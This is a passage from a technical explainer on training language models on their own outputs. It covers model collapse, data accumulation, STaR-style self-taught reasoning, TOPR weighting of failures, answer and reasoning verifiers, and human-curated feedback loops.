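In this example, the new policy always succeeds because both methods always work. When success depends partly on chance, imitation can fall far short of the best policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, which the old policy chooses equally often. After one round of imitating the successes, the policy chooses the better action only 50.5 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is one per cent of the possible gain. Even with unlimited data, it would take 110 rounds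 for the policy to choose the better action 90 per cent of the time.

Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the chi-square divergence between the new and old policies. This divergence is 9 in the first example, where the success rate rises from 0.1 to 1, and 0.0001 in the second. So if the policy hardly changes, the developer knows without a new test that it has hardly improved.

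The first gradient step on fresh successes has the same direction as the policy gradient. Later steps on the same batch do not, but they still move the model towards π₊. Russo therefore argues that the old successes are not stale, because they are samples from the distribution the model is learning to imitate.

### How a sampling error becomes permanent

A second round of imitation would leave the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 if samples were unlimited. But with ten successful samples per round, a round has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing the rarer method. A model that fits such a round exactly gives that method a probability of zero and never produces it again, so later rounds cannot restore it.

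Even if the rarer method survives, its share usually changes, and the next round samples from the changed share. The chance that two random answers use different methods starts at 0.32 and falls by 10 per cent a round on average, to 0.11 after ten rounds. Eventually only one method remains. It is the more common one with probability 0.8 and the rarer one with probability 0.2.

The errors add up because each round's errors become part of what the next round tries to reproduce.

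The same happens with a bell curve. Suppose a learner draws 100 samples from a curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats this with the new curve. Each fit underestimates the variance by 1 per cent on average, so the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13 per cent, because a few runs with large variances raise the average.

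The centre of the curve also drifts. After 100 rounds, its average squared distance from the starting point is 63 per cent of the original variance, exactly the amount of variance the curve has lost. Many separate runs together would therefore still cover the original range, but each would cover only a small part of it.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The model first loses unlikely events. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Their theorem for the bell curve uses a variance estimate that is correct on average, which removes the 1 per cent loss per round. The variance still shrinks to zero with certainty in the long run. Its average stays constant only because the variance grows in ever rarer runs.

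The test of this effect used a language model with 125 million parameters and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model was first trained on the real articles. It was then given the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and generated the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. The next model was trained on this data set and produced another, and the process continued for nine generations.

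The models were evaluated by their perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations kept none of the original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. These runs also trained for twice as many passes, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

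The models generated text with beam search, which added to the narrowing caused by sampling error. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out unlikely text even if the model has learned the right probabilities. In one example, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation. Penalising repetition made the results worse.

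### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the main experiment, each new data set replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) compared this with keeping all the earlier data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model generated a new data set of the same size, and they then trained a newly initialised model on either the new data alone or all the data so far.

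The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. The size-matched condition used as much data as the accumulated set, but all of it came from the latest model.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Fourth, replaced and size-matched | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely tokens | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
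| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

The size-matched result shows that a larger data set slows the decline but does not stop it. The loss fell slightly with accumulated data, but those models also trained for more steps, so the generated stories may not be what lowered it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which each model fits a line to data that the previous models generated. If the first model's error is 1, the error after n rounds is

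replaced: n

replaced and size-matched: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

accumulated: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After 100 rounds, these are 100, 5.2 and 1.63. The accumulated error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the newest data make up only 1/n of the total, so the squared error from their noise shrinks as 1/n².

Accumulation has a similar effect in the example with two methods. If the first batch contains eight solutions of the common kind and two of the rare kind, and the learner keeps every batch, the rare method never disappears from the data. On average, the chance that two answers use different methods falls from 0.32 to no lower than about 0.30, however many rounds follow.

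When a model repeatedly imitates its own outputs, the aim is to preserve the original distribution, so older data are preferable. This reverses the usual advice to prefer fresh samples because they match the current policy. The oldest data are closest to the original distribution, while the newest contain the errors of every round so far. A fresh, unfiltered output also gives the model no new information about the original data.

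In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse and considers recovery nearly impossible. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) instead notes that the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept, and how the sample size changes. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as avoiding collapse, while others use the term for any loss of variety.

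### Self-taught reasoning

A model can improve by repeatedly imitating its own outputs if they are filtered, because the filter adds information the model did not have. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model with 6 billion parameters writes out its reasoning for each question. The developers keep the reasoning that leads to the correct answer, train on it, and repeat the process with the improved model. The method reached 72.5 per cent on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for the same model trained to give answers directly and 73.0 per cent for a model 30 times as large.

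Each round restarts from the original model, which limits overfitting. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that later variants continue from the latest model. Restarting does not remove every error, because the latest model still generates the training data. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation was a fresh copy of the original model trained on the previous generation's text, after a quality filter had removed half of it. Word variety still fell, though the rate differed between models.

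In STaR, the model learns nothing from questions it fails on every attempt, so progress stops when it can solve no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore show the model the correct answer to a failed question, ask it to write reasoning that leads there, and train on this reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. This extends the data to questions the model could not solve unaided, but the samples no longer come from the old policy conditioned on success. They may include reasoning that the model would almost never have produced without the hint.

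Training only on correct answers can also make a model worse at judging its own reliability. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often improves accuracy but greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Learning from failures too

On hard problems, discarding failures wastes most of the data, but training on them without weights is unstable. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. The learner raises the log probability of each success and lowers that of each failure. Log probability has no lower limit, so the learner can keep improving its score by making a stored failure less and less likely, and this eventually damages the whole model. The problem corrects itself with fresh samples, because the model stops producing the failure and so stops training on it, whereas a stored failure stays in the data.

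Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat the two kinds of sample differently. If b is the policy that wrote the answers, their method, TOPR, uses the weights

success: 1

failure: min(π(y)/b(y), 1)

A failure that has become ten times less likely therefore has a weight of 0.1, and its influence fades as the model unlearns it. Ordinary importance weights would also give 0.1 to a success that has become ten times less likely, but here it keeps its full weight, so the model can recover it. No weight exceeds 1, which limits the variance but, as usual, adds some bias.

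In the example with two methods, a learner with a separate probability for each answer would end at 0.8 and 0.2 with TOPR, just as with imitation. The failures would affect how the learner reaches those probabilities, but not their final values. If success depends partly on chance, the failures also change the final values. In Russo's example, TOPR would choose the better action 51.9 per cent of the time instead of 50.5, still far from always.

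Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then trained on them in a single pass. Training without weights worked at first, but by the end most of the model's answers were unusable. PPO soon stalled because most samples left its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and ended with much better results than training on successes alone.

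The best results came when successes had about 10 to 20 per cent of the influence. A developer can set this share by subtracting a constant c from every reward, which multiplies the influence of successes by 1 − c and that of failures by 1 + c. If half the answers are correct, c = 0.7 gives successes a 15 per cent share. As with other limited weights, the constant changes what the model learns.

Full importance weights performed as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, which also limited the size of each update. When the researchers loosened that limit and used data that was 60 per cent failures, training with full weights raised the share of bad answers from 12 to 31 per cent. TOPR still improved on the original model.

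They also ran TOPR for several rounds, generating new answers each time. In one version, they generated 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with failures. This version reached 79.6 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 75.4 per cent when they sampled from all the answers. It helped less in the early rounds on harder problems, where correct answers were scarce.

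### What the filter has to check

A filter that checks only the final answer keeps some solutions with faulty reasoning. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds and compared four filters. The strictest filter also checked the arithmetic, looked for contradictions between steps, and rejected impossible values such as negative numbers of people. It discarded 34 per cent of the solutions that had correct answers.

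The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps, so a higher value means less variety.

| Filter | Before | Best round | Round 5 | Overlap, round 1 | Overlap, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 82.1 | 73.2 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Correct answer | 80.5 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
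| Most common answer | 80.5 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer and checked steps | 80.5 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Without a filter, accuracy rose in the first round and then fell below its starting point. Filtering by answer stopped the collapse, but the gains levelled off after the second round. Choosing the model's most common answer worked almost as well, although it uses no answer key.

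The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the unfiltered condition kept only one solution per problem, or 7,473 in the first round, while the answer filter kept 46,836. The strict filter was also less strict than its description suggests. It accepted solutions if at least 80 per cent of the arithmetic it could parse was correct, and it passed those with no parseable arithmetic. Zhang reports no repeated training runs, though the five-point lead is larger than the one- or two-point differences between repeated evaluations.

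A good filter can make generated data more useful. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset beat unfiltered data by a wide margin and sometimes beat a full set of human-written examples. But a filter can also make the data less diverse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study verifiers that compare outputs with a small, unrepresentative set of real examples, such as one hospital's records. They prove that such selection speeds up collapse, because the verifier rejects good outputs that its examples do not cover.

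### When people choose the outputs

Users also act as a filter. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the one the user picks may end up in a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assume that a user picks an output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it. If users choose from many options and each new model fits the chosen outputs exactly, the distribution after t rounds is

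pₜ(x) proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t · r(x))

This is the best policy for a learner that maximises reward with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model. The penalty weakens with every round, so in the end only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to each other.

Small preferences therefore end up deciding which method dominates. If users prefer the rarer of the two correct methods by 0.1 on this scale, the methods are equally common after 14 rounds, and after 60 rounds the initially more common one has fallen from 80 per cent to about 1 per cent. Unlike sampling error, this loss of variety would occur even with unlimited data.

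Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a generator of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Mixing in two real pictures for every selected one kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose.

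Real data protect less well against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not stop malicious choices from misdirecting the model. Users' tastes may also change in response to the model, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that this changes where the process settles.

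### Loss of variety

Fresh samples do not prevent a loss of variety either. In the example with two methods, if the learner has a separate score for each answer, the first policy-gradient step raises the common method's score four times as much as the rare one's. Exact imitation stops at a ratio of four to one, but further policy-gradient steps keep increasing that ratio. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, in a family of language models, reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the original model's diversity on GSM8K as probability concentrated on the dominant correct strategy. The models still varied their wording while expressing the same content, so a measure of word overlap, such as Zhang's, can miss much of the loss.

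Training several models can preserve more variety than training one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of generated data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, which together produced the data for the next round. A single model did best for only the first few rounds, while groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. This fits the bell-curve example, in which separate runs drift in different directions and together cover more of the original range than any one of them. But each model in a larger group has less data to learn from, which may explain why 16 models did worse than four.
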